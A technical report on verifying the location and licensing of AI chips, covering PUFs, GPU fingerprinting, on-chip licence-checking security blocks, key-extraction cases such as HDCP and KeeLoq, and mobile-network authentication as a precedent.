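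Limiting how many responses the chip gives out looks more practical. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) reported that nobody had yet broken a 64-stage XOR PUF with more than nine circuits when a protocol prevented open access and limited attackers to 100 million challenge-response pairs. A daily 256-bit check would reveal fewer than 500,000 pairs in five years. The limit would have to be built into the hardware, because the owner of an AI chip controls much of its software.

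### Fingerprinting existing GPUs

An arbiter PUF has to be part of a chip's design, but GPUs already on the market differ slightly from one another. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes using these differences for location checks because an attacker with laboratory equipment might extract a GPU's stored keys. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would run a fingerprinting program on it with many random seeds and record the results. Later, a server would send the GPU one of the recorded seeds that had not yet been used for a check, compare the GPU's fingerprint with the record and measure how long the reply took.

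The program makes the GPU's processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, compete for a shared counter. Each unit reads the counter and adds one to it, so the values show the order in which the units reached it. That order differs between GPUs. The program repeats this many times, using the seed to choose which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits first. The fingerprint is the combined list of counter values.

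Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs and ran the program on each one ten times with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and compared the other two with it. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. A separate test with 16 seeds on eight GPUs confirmed that different seeds give different fingerprints.

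This is good evidence that the fingerprints carry information about individual GPUs, but the test was small. The 95% confidence interval for the 100% result goes down to 98.5%. An error rate of 1.5% would mean 75,000 wrong results a day for five million GPUs checked daily. The test also only involved matching fingerprints to one of 24 known GPUs, whereas a regulator would have to reject GPUs that nobody had registered.

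Tee and Happel say that the method needs testing on more GPUs and seeds, at different temperatures, and after GPUs have aged, moved or lost power. Until then, it will be unclear whether some of the differences come from the GPUs or from the servers they were in. Recording eight runs for each of 1,826 daily checks would also occupy every GPU for almost 12 hours at the factory. Each GPU should have different seeds, because otherwise an owner who received a seed for one GPU could run it on the others and save the answers.

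The largest open problem is whether someone could predict a GPU's fingerprint without having the GPU. An H200 has only 132 active streaming multiprocessors. If the order in which they reach the counter depends mainly on a few hundred fixed delays, an attacker might learn those delays, much as attackers learn the 65 weights of an arbiter PUF. Tee and Happel can't rule this out, because NVIDIA doesn't publish enough about how its GPUs work and they had to develop the program by trial and error. They suggest keeping several different fingerprinting programs in reserve, which would force an attacker to prepare for programs they had never seen.

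### The timing problem

A chip can compute a MAC in microseconds, so nearly all the delay in a location check comes from the network. With a fingerprint, the delay includes 2.9 seconds of computation. If the verifier can predict the running time only to within 1%, its measurement is uncertain by 29 milliseconds. In that time, light can travel about 2,900 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which is farther than from Singapore to Hong Kong. To locate a GPU to within 100 kilometres, the verifier would have to know the running time to within a millisecond, or about 0.03%.

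An owner could also make the program run faster, for example by raising the GPU's clock speed. A 7% improvement would save about 200 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel to the other side of the world and back. The owner would have to do this without changing the fingerprint, and nobody has established whether that is possible.

Adding a quick MAC to the slow fingerprint wouldn't solve this, because an owner who had extracted the key could put it in a decoy near the server and let the real GPU compute the fingerprint somewhere else. Dividing the run into a thousand exchanges of 2.9 milliseconds, each with a new seed, might work better. An uncertainty of 1% would then correspond to only 2.9 kilometres. Tee and Happel didn't test whether such short runs could still identify a GPU.

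Fingerprints seem better suited to inspections. An inspector standing beside a GPU already knows where it is and only needs to confirm that it is the registered one, so an extra fraction of a second doesn't matter.

### Replaying a stable fingerprint

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a different fingerprint, for customers who rent GPUs and want to check that they are getting the machine they paid for. A program measures how many clock cycles each streaming multiprocessor takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. It summarises the resulting map of delays in a certificate, together with hashes of the measurements and the code. Anyone can check the certificate without a GPU.

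The map stayed stable during six hours of heavy work on an RTX 5090, with delays typically varying by only 0.09 cycles. The method also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but these are different products with different numbers of streaming multiprocessors. A chip regulator would need the map to distinguish two GPUs of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this comparison doesn't show it can.

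To check location, they timed signals to the host computer from 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a worldwide internet measurement network. After discarding one physically impossible reading, they placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They placed an older V100, which had fewer measuring devices nearby, within 270 kilometres.

Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a computer in an approved country from answering for a GPU elsewhere, since that computer couldn't reproduce the GPU's map. But the computer could send a stored copy of the map. Alpay and Alpay describe no nonce or seed from the verifier, and the hashes show only that the data hasn't changed since the program computed them. An owner could record the map, move the GPU abroad, add a little noise to the old measurements and compute new hashes. The network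 test would still give the approved location because it measures the distance to the host computer, not to the GPU.

Asking for a random part of the map wouldn't help much, because a map of 170 streaming multiprocessors and 32 memory locations has only 5,440 entries and an owner could store them all. The more stable the fingerprint, the longer the stored copy remains useful. If a customer runs their own program on a rented GPU, the provider would at least have to interfere with that program to fake the measurements. A regulator is in a weaker position because the owner controls the whole machine. Alpay and Alpay call the guarantee "not tamper-proof" and recommend using the manufacturer's attestation where it is available.

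### Quantum resistance without a proof

None of these methods is vulnerable to Shor's algorithm. Rührmair and colleagues noted in 2010 that strong PUFs can avoid relying on the difficulty of factoring or discrete logarithms, but that they depend on other computational and physical assumptions. The main one is that nobody can predict the response to a new challenge. Researchers using an ordinary PC showed that this is false for arbiter PUFs.

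HMAC also rests on an assumption about SHA-256, but cryptographers have spent decades attacking it, and every chip that uses it benefits from their work. Each new PUF design needs its own tests, and a GPU fingerprint may need new ones for every generation of hardware. An attacker with a better learning method could also break chips already in use, using responses recorded years earlier.

A regulator could still use a fingerprint alongside a MAC, so that someone who extracted a GPU's key would have to imitate its fingerprint too. If an attacker later learned to predict the fingerprint, the MAC would still protect any GPU whose key remained secret. If the regulator relied on the fingerprint alone, it could no longer identify that GPU remotely, because nobody can give a chip new manufacturing differences.

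## Usage licences without public-key cryptography

A chip that attests must hold a secret whether it uses a signature or a MAC, but a chip that only checks licences needs a secret only if it uses a MAC. The chip's owner might then try to extract that secret and forge licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists such forgery as a key risk. Signatures are therefore the natural choice for licences, and the case for shared keys depends on how much harm a stolen key can do.

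### Petrie's security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each AI chip. Every block controls a simple but essential piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data left or right. It also keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its piece of logic and the chip's calculations go wrong. In the main design, a block renews its allowance as follows:

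1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authority.
2. The authority signs the nonce with its private key, and this signature is the licence.
3. The owner returns the licence to the block.
4. The block checks the licence with the authority's public key and increases its allowance.

The allowance has to run out by itself because the owner of a smuggled chip could shield the chip from any stop signal. The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice. Petrie also describes blocks that number their licences by programming antifuses. Five years of daily licences would take about 2,000 antifuses. But an owner who cut off the programming voltage might keep the count from advancing and reuse an old licence.

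*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier proposed checking licences in firmware, which an update could add to existing GPUs. An attacker would have to defeat only that one check, whereas with security blocks they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

The authority's public key is part of each block's wiring, so the factory has no secret to install and an attacker with a microscope would find none to steal. But nobody can change the key later, even if someone steals the matching private key or computes it with a quantum computer. To limit the damage, Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, but each wired-in key would require changing the masks that print the chip's circuits.

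Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The estimate relies on the 8,958-gate circuit in *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011). That circuit uses a 163-bit curve, which an ordinary computer could break in about 2^81 steps, compared with 2^192 for P-384. A real block should use a larger curve, which would take up more space.

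### A shared key in each block

In case quantum computers break the signatures, Petrie proposes that some blocks use a 256-bit key, which the factory writes into antifuses and shares with the authority. The block sends a random nonce. In the simplest version, the authority encrypts the nonce with AES-256 and returns the result as the licence. The block encrypts the nonce too and accepts the licence if the results match. A random guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of passing. If licences granted allowances of different sizes, the authority could use AES-CMAC to cover both the nonce and the allowance.

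Unlike a signature-checking block, an AES block also has to hide its key from power measurements. Petrie gives the area of a protected AES core as 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre process, but that is only enough for a few dozen gates. *Domain-Oriented Masking* (2016) presents a protected AES design that needs about 6,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, 10,000 such cores would use about 0.3% of an H100's transistors. AES-256 and the antifuses would add to this, but Petrie's conclusion that the blocks would fit in less than 1% of the chip still looks reasonable.

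Petrie recommends a different key for each block, so that a stolen key unlocks only the block it came from. An attacker then gains little by taking a chip apart to read its antifuses, because doing so ruins the only chip the keys work on. The attacker has to get the keys out of a working chip, for example by measuring its power consumption. In a location check, by contrast, a key from a ruined chip would still work in a decoy computer.

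Petrie aims to prevent anyone from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. If each chip had 10,000 shared-key blocks, an attacker would need up to 100 million keys to unlock that many. At one minute per key, this would take 190 years on one machine or about two years on 100 machines. Unique keys make a large attack take a lot of machine time, but attackers who can automate the measurements could still carry one out.

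Storing a separate random key for every block would take 320 kilobytes per chip, or 1.6 terabytes for five million chips. The authority could instead derive the block keys from each chip's device key:

K_b = KDF(K_i, b),

where K_i is the device key and b is the block's number. The factory would put only the derived keys into the blocks, and the authority would have no more to store than it needs for attestation.

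### Licences made of secret bits

Petrie's other alternative uses no cryptography, in case researchers find a flaw in an algorithm or in the circuit that runs it. The factory writes 10,000 random bits into a block's antifuses and gives the authority a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 of those positions, and the block only has to check that the licence contains the 50 bits stored there.

Each licence reveals some of the secret, so Petrie limits these blocks to roughly one licence a month. Allowing for some restarts, a block would use about 100 licences in five years and reveal at most 5,000 bits. An owner who had kept every licence would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25. Petrie estimates that this would take about 2^25 (34 million) guesses, or a year if the block allowed one attempt per second.

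This estimate is too optimistic if the block generates a fresh nonce after each failed guess. The following calculation is not Petrie's. For any position in the nonce, there is a 1/2 chance that the owner already knows the bit and a 1/2 chance that they must guess, in which case they are right half the time. They therefore get each bit right with probability 3/4, and all 50 with probability

(3/4)^50 ≈ 1 in 1.8 million.

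The answer differs from Petrie's because the number of unknown bits varies from one nonce to the next. Some nonces require mostly bits that the owner knows, and these account for most of the successes. At one attempt per second, the average wait is 20 days.

Twenty days is less than the month of use each licence provides. If the block accepts guesses while it is running and adds each new allowance to the old one, the owner could gain time faster than they use it and run the block indefinitely. The other blocks in the chip can receive guesses at the same time, so thousands of them wouldn't slow the owner down much.

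The next table extends the calculation to other cases. In the "no overlap" rows, each licence reveals only new bits, which is the worst case for the authority. With random positions, some bits come up more than once, so 100 licences reveal about 39% of the secret.

| Secret bits | Bits per licence | Licences used | Share revealed | Chance per guess | Average wait at one guess per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
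| 10,000 | 50 | 100, no overlap | 50% | 1 in 1.8 million | 20 days |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100, random positions | 39% | 1 in 68 million | 2.2 years |
| 10,000 | 50 | 200, random positions | 63% | 1 in 25,000 | 7 hours |
| 20,000 | 100 | 100, no overlap | 50% | 1 in 3.1 trillion | 99,000 years |
| 20,000 | 100 | 200, random positions | 63% | 1 in 640 million | 20 years |

An owner who can restart a block to get a new nonce may be able to choose nonces that select unrevealed bits, which would raise the share back towards 50%. They could also request extra licences by reporting power cuts, since the allowance returns to zero at each restart. The authority would therefore need to limit licences per block.

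Doubling both numbers, to 100 bits out of 20,000, would fix the security margin with few extra resources. The chance that a guess succeeds would fall to about 3 in 10 trillion, and the design could tolerate twice the planned number of licences. Keeping the same nonce after a failed guess would help less, because the owner could still get a new one by restarting the block.

The amount of secret data is a bigger drawback. If all 10,000 blocks in a chip held 20,000 bits each, the chip would need 200 million antifuses, and the authority would have to store 125 terabytes for five million chips. The authority could instead generate the bits from a master key, but the scheme would then depend on cryptography again. Petrie mentions that PUFs could supply the bits instead of antifuses, but each block would then have to correct errors or accept some wrong bits, and accepting wrong bits would make guessing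 easier. Secret bits seem most useful as a backup in a few blocks.

### Mixing the designs

Petrie recommends putting several types of block in the same chip. Each block controls something the chip needs, so an attacker has to defeat every type. Someone who forged ECDSA signatures with a quantum computer could renew the signature blocks, but the shared-key blocks would still stop the chip. Likewise, the signature blocks would still stop the chip if a thief copied the authority's shared keys. Adding shared-key blocks therefore doesn't make a chip easier to unlock, even though they contain secrets.

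Only a minority of the blocks would need shared keys to provide protection if ECDSA were broken. If 1,000 of 10,000 blocks used them, an attacker who had broken ECDSA would still have to extract 1,000 keys from every chip or disable 1,000 circuits. Blocks that check hash-based signatures could provide similar protection without storing any secrets.

The protection is weaker if the different types share parts. For instance, a voltage glitch that corrupts the allowance counter could unlock any block that uses the same counter circuit, whatever kind of licence it checks. Petrie suggests using several physical layouts and varying the timing of the checks, so that one glitch is unlikely to affect thousands of blocks.

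Mixing designs also makes accidental shutdowns more likely, because every type of block needs its own licences. If the authority lost the keys for one type, all the chips would stop working even if the other keys were safe. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and issuing licences that last long enough (days) to restore a broken connection.

### Cost, reliability and control

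The blocks would add little to the size of a chip, but designing and testing them would take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes them as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no tamper-proof enclosure. Petrie answers that the most common tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the newest chips, and that an attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits to each chip.

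*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that AI chips with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, from when the manufacturer starts work. If NVIDIA started in January 2027, the new chips would displace older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Many of the new chips would still be running in the later 2030s, when the risk from quantum computers is higher, so it makes sense to include quantum-resistant blocks from the beginning.

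Reliability is a more serious concern, because a fault in one block can spoil a whole chip's calculations. If each block wrongly rejected one valid licence in a million, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one rejection at every renewal, or about 50,000 chips in a fleet of five million. A second attempt would fix random errors, but a permanent fault could make the chip useless. Ansari describes a less drastic proposal from the research organisation RAND, in which a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of normal performance.

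Data centres that are cut off from the internet for security would also have to send the nonces out. Petrie estimates that this would be about 10 kilobytes of data and acknowledges that owners may worry about secrets leaking with it. Nonces of 16 bytes for 10,000 blocks would come to 160 kilobytes per chip.

Petrie's 2025 paper leaves open the hardest question, which is who should issue the licences. In the 2024 paper, Petrie argued that chipmakers shouldn't decide who gets one, because they have a conflict of interest. They could still deliver licences that a regulator had approved. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one authority switch off their chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that several states could share control over what the chips may do.

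NVIDIA opposes any such control. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The campaign group says that the bill of that name forbids kill switches, but the version that Huizenga (2026) offered for the defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Security blocks would therefore probably need a separate law, such as the licensing bill that Foster plans to introduce.

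## What one extracted key can break

Extracting the secret key from one AI chip can expose every chip of that type or only that one, depending on how the factory assigned the keys. For each arrangement, the table shows how many devices an attacker would have to extract keys from to impersonate a whole fleet of five million, along with a real system that used that arrangement.

| Arrangement | Extractions needed to impersonate all five million | Real system |
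|---|---|---|
| The same key in every device | 1 | Philips Hue lamps |
| A master key inside devices in the field | 1 | KeeLoq garage door openers |
| Device keys that an attacker can combine | About 40 | HDCP video links |
| A separate key for each device, with no master key in the field | 5 million | Intel server processors |

### One firmware key for every lamp

Philips Hue lamps receive firmware updates by radio and check each one with AES-CCM, which encrypts the file and adds a MAC. Every lamp of the same model has the same key. In *IoT Goes Nuclear*, Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues recovered that key within a few days by measuring a lamp's power consumption with equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. They did this without having seen a genuine update for the lamp's new chip. Since the key that checks an update can also create one, they could then write firmware that any lamp of that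 model would accept.

They also found a bug that let them take over lamps by radio from a distance. Together, the key and the bug would allow an infected lamp to infect its neighbours. They estimated that if an infection could jump 100 metres, about 15,000 lamps scattered across Paris would be enough for it to spread through the whole city. They tested the two parts separately on their own lamps but never built a worm that combined them. Philips confirmed the findings and in October 2016 released an update that dealt with the radio bug by cutting the range of the takeover to about a metre, but did not address the shared key.

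Ronen and colleagues thought that shielding the chip from power measurements would cost too much for a lamp and wouldn't stop the key from leaking in other ways. They preferred giving each lamp its own key or checking updates with hash-based signatures. Shielding would add little to the price of an AI chip, but the key could still leak in other ways. The lamps also held a master key that the makers of all compatible products shared, and that key leaked in 2015.

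### A master key in the garage

KeeLoq is a cipher used in garage door remotes. Each remote has its own key, which the manufacturer derives from a master key, much as a chip factory could derive device keys. But the receiver also contains the master key, so that it can derive a new remote's key without contacting the manufacturer.

In *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World*, Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues (2008) extracted both individual remotes' keys and manufacturers' master keys from commercial products. Ten power traces were enough to clone a remote, which took a few minutes. Extracting the master key from a receiver typically took about 10,000 traces, but this is needed only once per manufacturer. Anyone with the master key, including a burglar who got it from a specialist, could then clone other remotes from a distance after overhearing at most two transmissions from each.

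In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts. Every computer that validates the network's transactions stores the same master key in an Intel enclave. The researchers extracted a different key from one computer's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the network's confidential data.

AI chips wouldn't contain the master key, but a regulator could still repeat KeeLoq's mistake by storing it on the servers that time the chips' replies. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), fewer than 500 servers could cover the world, and the regulator could rent them from cloud companies. If each server held the master key to check tags on the spot, the key would be in hundreds of buildings that other people run. The servers don't need the key, because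 they only have to time the reply immediately and can send the tag to a central verifier afterwards.

### Keys that combine

HDCP encrypts video on its way from a player to a television and lets each device check that the other has a licence. Its first version is closely related to a scheme that Rolf Blom published in the 1980s, which lets any two devices compute a shared key without contacting a server. Blom's scheme starts from a secret symmetric matrix, a table of numbers in which the number in row 1, column 2 equals the one in row 2, column 1, and so on.

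A 2 × 2 matrix is enough to show how it works. Suppose that the authority's secret matrix S has the rows (3, 5) and (5, 2). It gives each device a public pair of numbers v and a private pair u = Sv:

- The player has the public pair (1, 2). Its private pair is (3×1 + 5×2, 5×1 + 2×2) = (13, 9).
- The television has the public pair (2, 1). Its private pair is (3×2 + 5×1, 5×2 + 2×1) = (11, 12).

The devices exchange their public pairs. Each multiplies its own private numbers by the other's public numbers and adds the products. The player gets 13×2 + 9×1 = 35, and the television gets 11×1 + 12×2 = 35. The sums match because S is symmetric, and an eavesdropper who has seen only the public pairs can't compute them.

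Now suppose that an attacker extracts both private pairs. They know that S has the rows (a, b) and (b, c), so the player's pair gives

a + 2b = 13 and b + 2c = 9,

and the television's pair gives

2a + b = 11 and 2b + c = 12.

The solution, a = 3, b = 5 and c = 2, is the authority's secret. The attacker can now make keys for any other device. For example, a device with the public pair (1, 1) has the private pair (8, 7). The player's keys alone would have given only two equations for three unknowns.

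HDCP uses a 40 × 40 matrix and 56-bit numbers that wrap around at 2^56. Each public vector consists of 20 ones and 20 zeros, so a device only adds up 20 of its private numbers. In 2001 Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that the keys of 40 suitable devices would reveal the matrix within seconds on a desktop computer. In their simulations, 40 random devices were enough 30% of the time and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time. Attackers could also check in advance whether a set of devices would work, because devices give out their public vectors freely.

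They also did not have to break into any devices, because a manufacturer could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, or $1.60 a set. Crosby and colleagues concluded that the authority was in effect selling much of its master secret to every licensee. They recommended abandoning HDCP, but Hollywood was still relying on it five years later, according to Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006).

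In 2010 someone posted the HDCP master key online. Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed that the key was real and that anyone could use it to make working device keys. According to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*, an Intel spokesman said that a pirate would still have to build hardware to use them and that the company would take legal action if necessary. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* presents the leak as the defeat that Crosby and colleagues had predicted. The leak did have the consequences they described, but the posting alone doesn't show how the master key got out. Someone might have reconstructed it from device keys or copied it from the authority.

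HDCP's designers chose Blom's scheme to keep the circuit below 10,000 gates. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard cryptography would fit in 30,000, which is negligible in an AI chip. Blom's scheme might still be useful for letting any two parts of a server recognise each other without matching keys installed in advance, and it isn't vulnerable to Shor's algorithm. But to withstand the extraction of 10,000 chips' keys, every chip would need to store about 10,000 numbers, or 320 kilobytes at 256 bits each. A chip that only has to authenticate itself to a regulator doesn't need Blom's scheme, because device keys derived with HMAC can't be combined to compute other keys.

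### One identity in many places

When each chip has its own key, extracting one key exposes only that chip's identity. The attacker can still copy that identity into as many machines as they like, just as they could with an extracted private signing key.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Intel server processors. For under $1,000, they built a device that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. Earlier researchers had priced such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang's team used the device to extract the private key used to authenticate one machine, although Intel's attestation service rated that machine as fully up to date. With the key, they could use any computer to sign false reports that would appear to customers to come from a genuine, protected Intel machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running AI software without protection, by presenting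 a report from a GPU in a different computer.

One key did so much damage because these customers only check that a machine is genuine, not which machine it is. A regulator who asks for a particular chip by its ID is harder to fool. To hide the absence of 1,000 registered GPUs, a smuggler needs 1,000 keys and a decoy computer that answers with them. The extraction also has to leave each GPU working, because a destroyed GPU isn't worth smuggling.

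Having to extract a separate key from each chip may not be enough to deter smugglers. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report of a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia, or about $37,000 per chip. At that price, spending a few thousand dollars to extract each key could be worthwhile. The same article cites a very rough estimate that smugglers took 100,000 GPUs into China in 2024. If each key took a week to extract, one laboratory bench would need about 1,900 years to extract that many. If each took an hour, a dozen benches could do it in a year. Separate keys force smugglers to repeat the extraction for every chip, but this protects the fleet only if each extraction is slow or expensive.

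### What NVIDIA promises

Some advocates of location checks treat key extraction as impossible. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which ASF wrote with GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, describes the private key in an advanced chip as "unextractable".

NVIDIA's white paper on the security features of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs lists "basic physical attacks", such as devices that tap the connections between chips, among the threats the design addresses, but lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. NVIDIA therefore doesn't claim to prevent someone from extracting a GPU's key, though this doesn't mean that anyone has done so. Tee and Happel name focused ion beams, which can cut and rewire circuits, and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might do this. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and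 hard to remove because it is on the chip itself, but the article adds that this might not deter a motivated attacker, given the stakes.

The processor makers take a similar position. After Chuang and colleagues reported their attack, Intel (2025) said that such physical attacks remained out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. These policies suit a cloud customer who trusts the operator to guard the building, but not a regulator who is checking the operator.

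A governance key could be better protected than the Intel key was. If it never left a MAC circuit on the chip, an attacker couldn't get it by tapping the memory connections and would have to measure or open the chip itself. But the fall in price from $170,000 to under $1,000 is a reason to distrust any estimate of what extraction will cost over a chip's lifetime.

### Spotting duplicates

A verifier that gives each chip a unique ID can look for the same ID in two places. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining timed checks with a central registry of chips. Suppose a server in Frankfurt and another in Singapore, about 10,000 kilometres apart, each get a reply within 10 milliseconds from what is supposedly the same chip. Each reply must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the two replies arrive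 within an hour of each other, the key exists in at least two places, because nobody could have moved the chip that far in that time.

Shared keys have a small advantage here because every check has to go through someone who holds the key, so a central verifier automatically sees every use of an ID. With signatures, thousands of customers can check reports on their own and never notice that they are all dealing with the same chip. A regulator could also see every use with signatures by requiring customers to forward the reports.

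Neither method catches a smuggler who has a decoy answer every check and keeps the real GPU from ever contacting the verifier, because only one copy of the key is then visible. An inspector could find the decoy by visiting the data centre, and a physical fingerprint might expose it remotely if the timing and prediction problems can be solved.

Finding a duplicate also doesn't show which copy is the original. A dealer might extract a GPU's key before selling the GPU to an honest company, whose GPU would then appear to be in two countries. Both copies would give correct tags, so the regulator should inspect the GPU before punishing its owner.

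### Revoking a stolen key

A verifier that learns of a theft can revoke the stolen key, meaning it stops accepting it. If each chip has its own key, revocation affects only that chip. If the whole fleet shares one key, the verifier would have to reject all five million chips or keep accepting forgeries, because fused keys can't be replaced. Theft of the master key would force the same choice for every chip whose key was derived from it. The factory could limit the damage by using a new master key for every 10,000 chips. The resulting 500 master keys would take up only 16 kilobytes, but the verifier should store them in separate places so that a thief can't take them all at once.

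HDCP had a revocation list too, which players had to check before sending video. As Crosby and colleagues pointed out, the list is useless against someone with the master matrix, who can create a device that isn't on it. A chip regulator could do better by keeping a list of every ID the factory has issued and rejecting all others. But a thief with the master key could still impersonate any chip on the list.

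Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain networks have responded to their attack by accepting only processors in known, secure locations. A regulator that wanted to do the same would need its own inspectors to confirm where the chips are.

Revocation works equally well for signatures, where the manufacturer revokes the chip's certificate. Every customer who checks signatures then needs an up-to-date list of revoked certificates, whereas a central MAC verifier only has to update its own records. Revocation doesn't stop a smuggled GPU from running in either case, unless the GPU also needs regular licences.

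## Mobile networks as a precedent

Mobile phone networks are the largest working example of device authentication with shared keys. Each SIM card contains a secret key K, and the subscriber's operator keeps a copy in a protected computer system called the authentication centre. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (Basin, Radomirović and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of mobile subscribers at about 5 billion, a thousand times the number of chips in a fleet of five million AI chips.

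When subscribers travel abroad, foreign networks check their SIM cards without learning the secret key K. A regulator would face much the same problem if it wanted inspectors in other countries to check chips without giving them the keys.

### How the card and the network check each other

The protocol is called authentication and key agreement (AKA). It arrived with 3G, and *How Deep Learning Helps Compromising USIM* (2020) notes that 4G and 5G keep its main structure. The card and the authentication centre share K, and each also keeps a counter, the sequence number SQN. Leaving out a short field of settings, the standard from 3GPP (2022), the group that specifies mobile networks, works as follows:

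1. The phone sends the subscriber's identity, and the authentication centre looks up K.
2. The centre picks a random 128-bit challenge, RAND, and the next sequence number. It computes a tag, MAC = f1(K, SQN ‖ RAND), and the expected response, XRES = f2(K, RAND). It also derives two session keys, CK = f3(K, RAND) and IK = f4(K, RAND), and a mask, AK = f5(K, RAND).
3. The network sends the card RAND, SQN ⊕ AK and MAC.
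4. The card computes AK, recovers SQN and recomputes the MAC. If the MAC is wrong or the sequence number isn't fresh, the card refuses to answer.
5. Otherwise the card returns RES = f2(K, RAND) and gives the phone CK and IK.
6. The network compares RES with XRES. If they match, the phone and the network encrypt their traffic with CK and use IK to detect changes to it.

The MAC proves that the network is genuine. GSM, the second-generation system, had no such proof, so its cards answered challenges from anyone. The mask hides the sequence number, which an eavesdropper could otherwise use to recognise a subscriber.

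A fresh nonce from the card would have been simpler than a counter, but as Basin and colleagues explain, older cards couldn't generate random numbers. Counters can get out of step when messages go missing, so the card needs a way to report its own value. An attacker can use this repair procedure to track people by replaying an old challenge, because the subscriber it was meant for returns a different error message from everyone else. An AI chip can generate its own nonces, so it could check that a command is fresh without a counter.

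AKA is also a precedent for quantum resistance. *The impact of quantum computing on real-world security* (2019), a study of 5G, describes f1 to f5 as secret-key functions, which Shor's algorithm can't attack. K can be 128 or 256 bits long. 5G also uses public-key encryption to hide the subscriber's identity over the air, so an attacker with a quantum computer could identify the subscriber but couldn't impersonate them.

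### Checking a card abroad

A visited network has no copy of K, so in 3G the home operator sends it a batch of authentication vectors. Each vector contains the results of step 2 for one challenge: RAND, XRES, CK, IK, the masked sequence number and the MAC. At the lengths 3GPP specifies, a vector is at most 80 bytes.

The visited network uses each vector once, in order, and doesn't need to contact the home operator until the batch runs out. Different networks may hold batches for the same subscriber, so a card can accept a sequence number that arrives late if it is among the last 32. The vectors resemble the recorded challenge–response pairs of a strong PUF, except that the home operator can make more at any time.

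A visited network can't work out K from the vectors, but it has the right answer before it sends the challenge, so it could claim that a subscriber was on its network when they were at home. The 3G standard deals with this by assuming that the home operator trusts the visited network.

5G requires less of that trust. Under the current standard (3GPP, 2026), the home operator makes one vector per request and sends a hash of the expected response instead of the response. The visited network hashes the card's answer and compares the two hashes. It then forwards the answer to the home operator, which checks it against the expected response before releasing the session key. The expected response also depends on the visited network's name, so one network can't use an answer meant for another.

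3GPP warns that this doesn't stop fraud unless the home operator acts on the result. It suggests refusing to register a subscriber on a network that hasn't authenticated them recently, and applying stricter checks to partners that the operator trusts less.

Basin and colleagues had to piece together the security goals of 5G AKA from 722 pages of standards, and then tested a model of the protocol with a protocol-checking program. According to *It Takes a Village* (2025), a later account of that analysis, the most serious flaw they found let an attacker confuse the home network about which subscriber it was dealing with, so that one customer could be charged for another's data. The attack didn't require breaking the cryptography. In a scheme for AI chips, every message between the inspector and the key holder should therefore include the chip's ID and a number identifying that check.

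### Authentication vectors for AI chips

Suppose that a US agency holds the device keys and that inspectors in Brazil want to check 2,000 GPUs there once a month for a year. For each check, the agency picks a random nonce N and computes

T = HMAC(K_i, N ‖ ID_i) and h = SHA-256(T),

where K_i is the chip's device key and ID_i is its identifier. The agency gives the inspectors ID_i, N and h, but not T. With 8 bytes for the identifier and 32 each for the nonce and the hash, the year's 24,000 entries take up 1.7 MB. The check of chip 731 in March then goes as follows:

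1. The inspectors' server in Brazil sends chip 731 its nonce for March and starts a timer.
2. The chip computes T and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer, hashes T and compares the result with h.
4. If they match, the inspectors know at once that someone with the chip's key answered, and the timer limits how far away they were.
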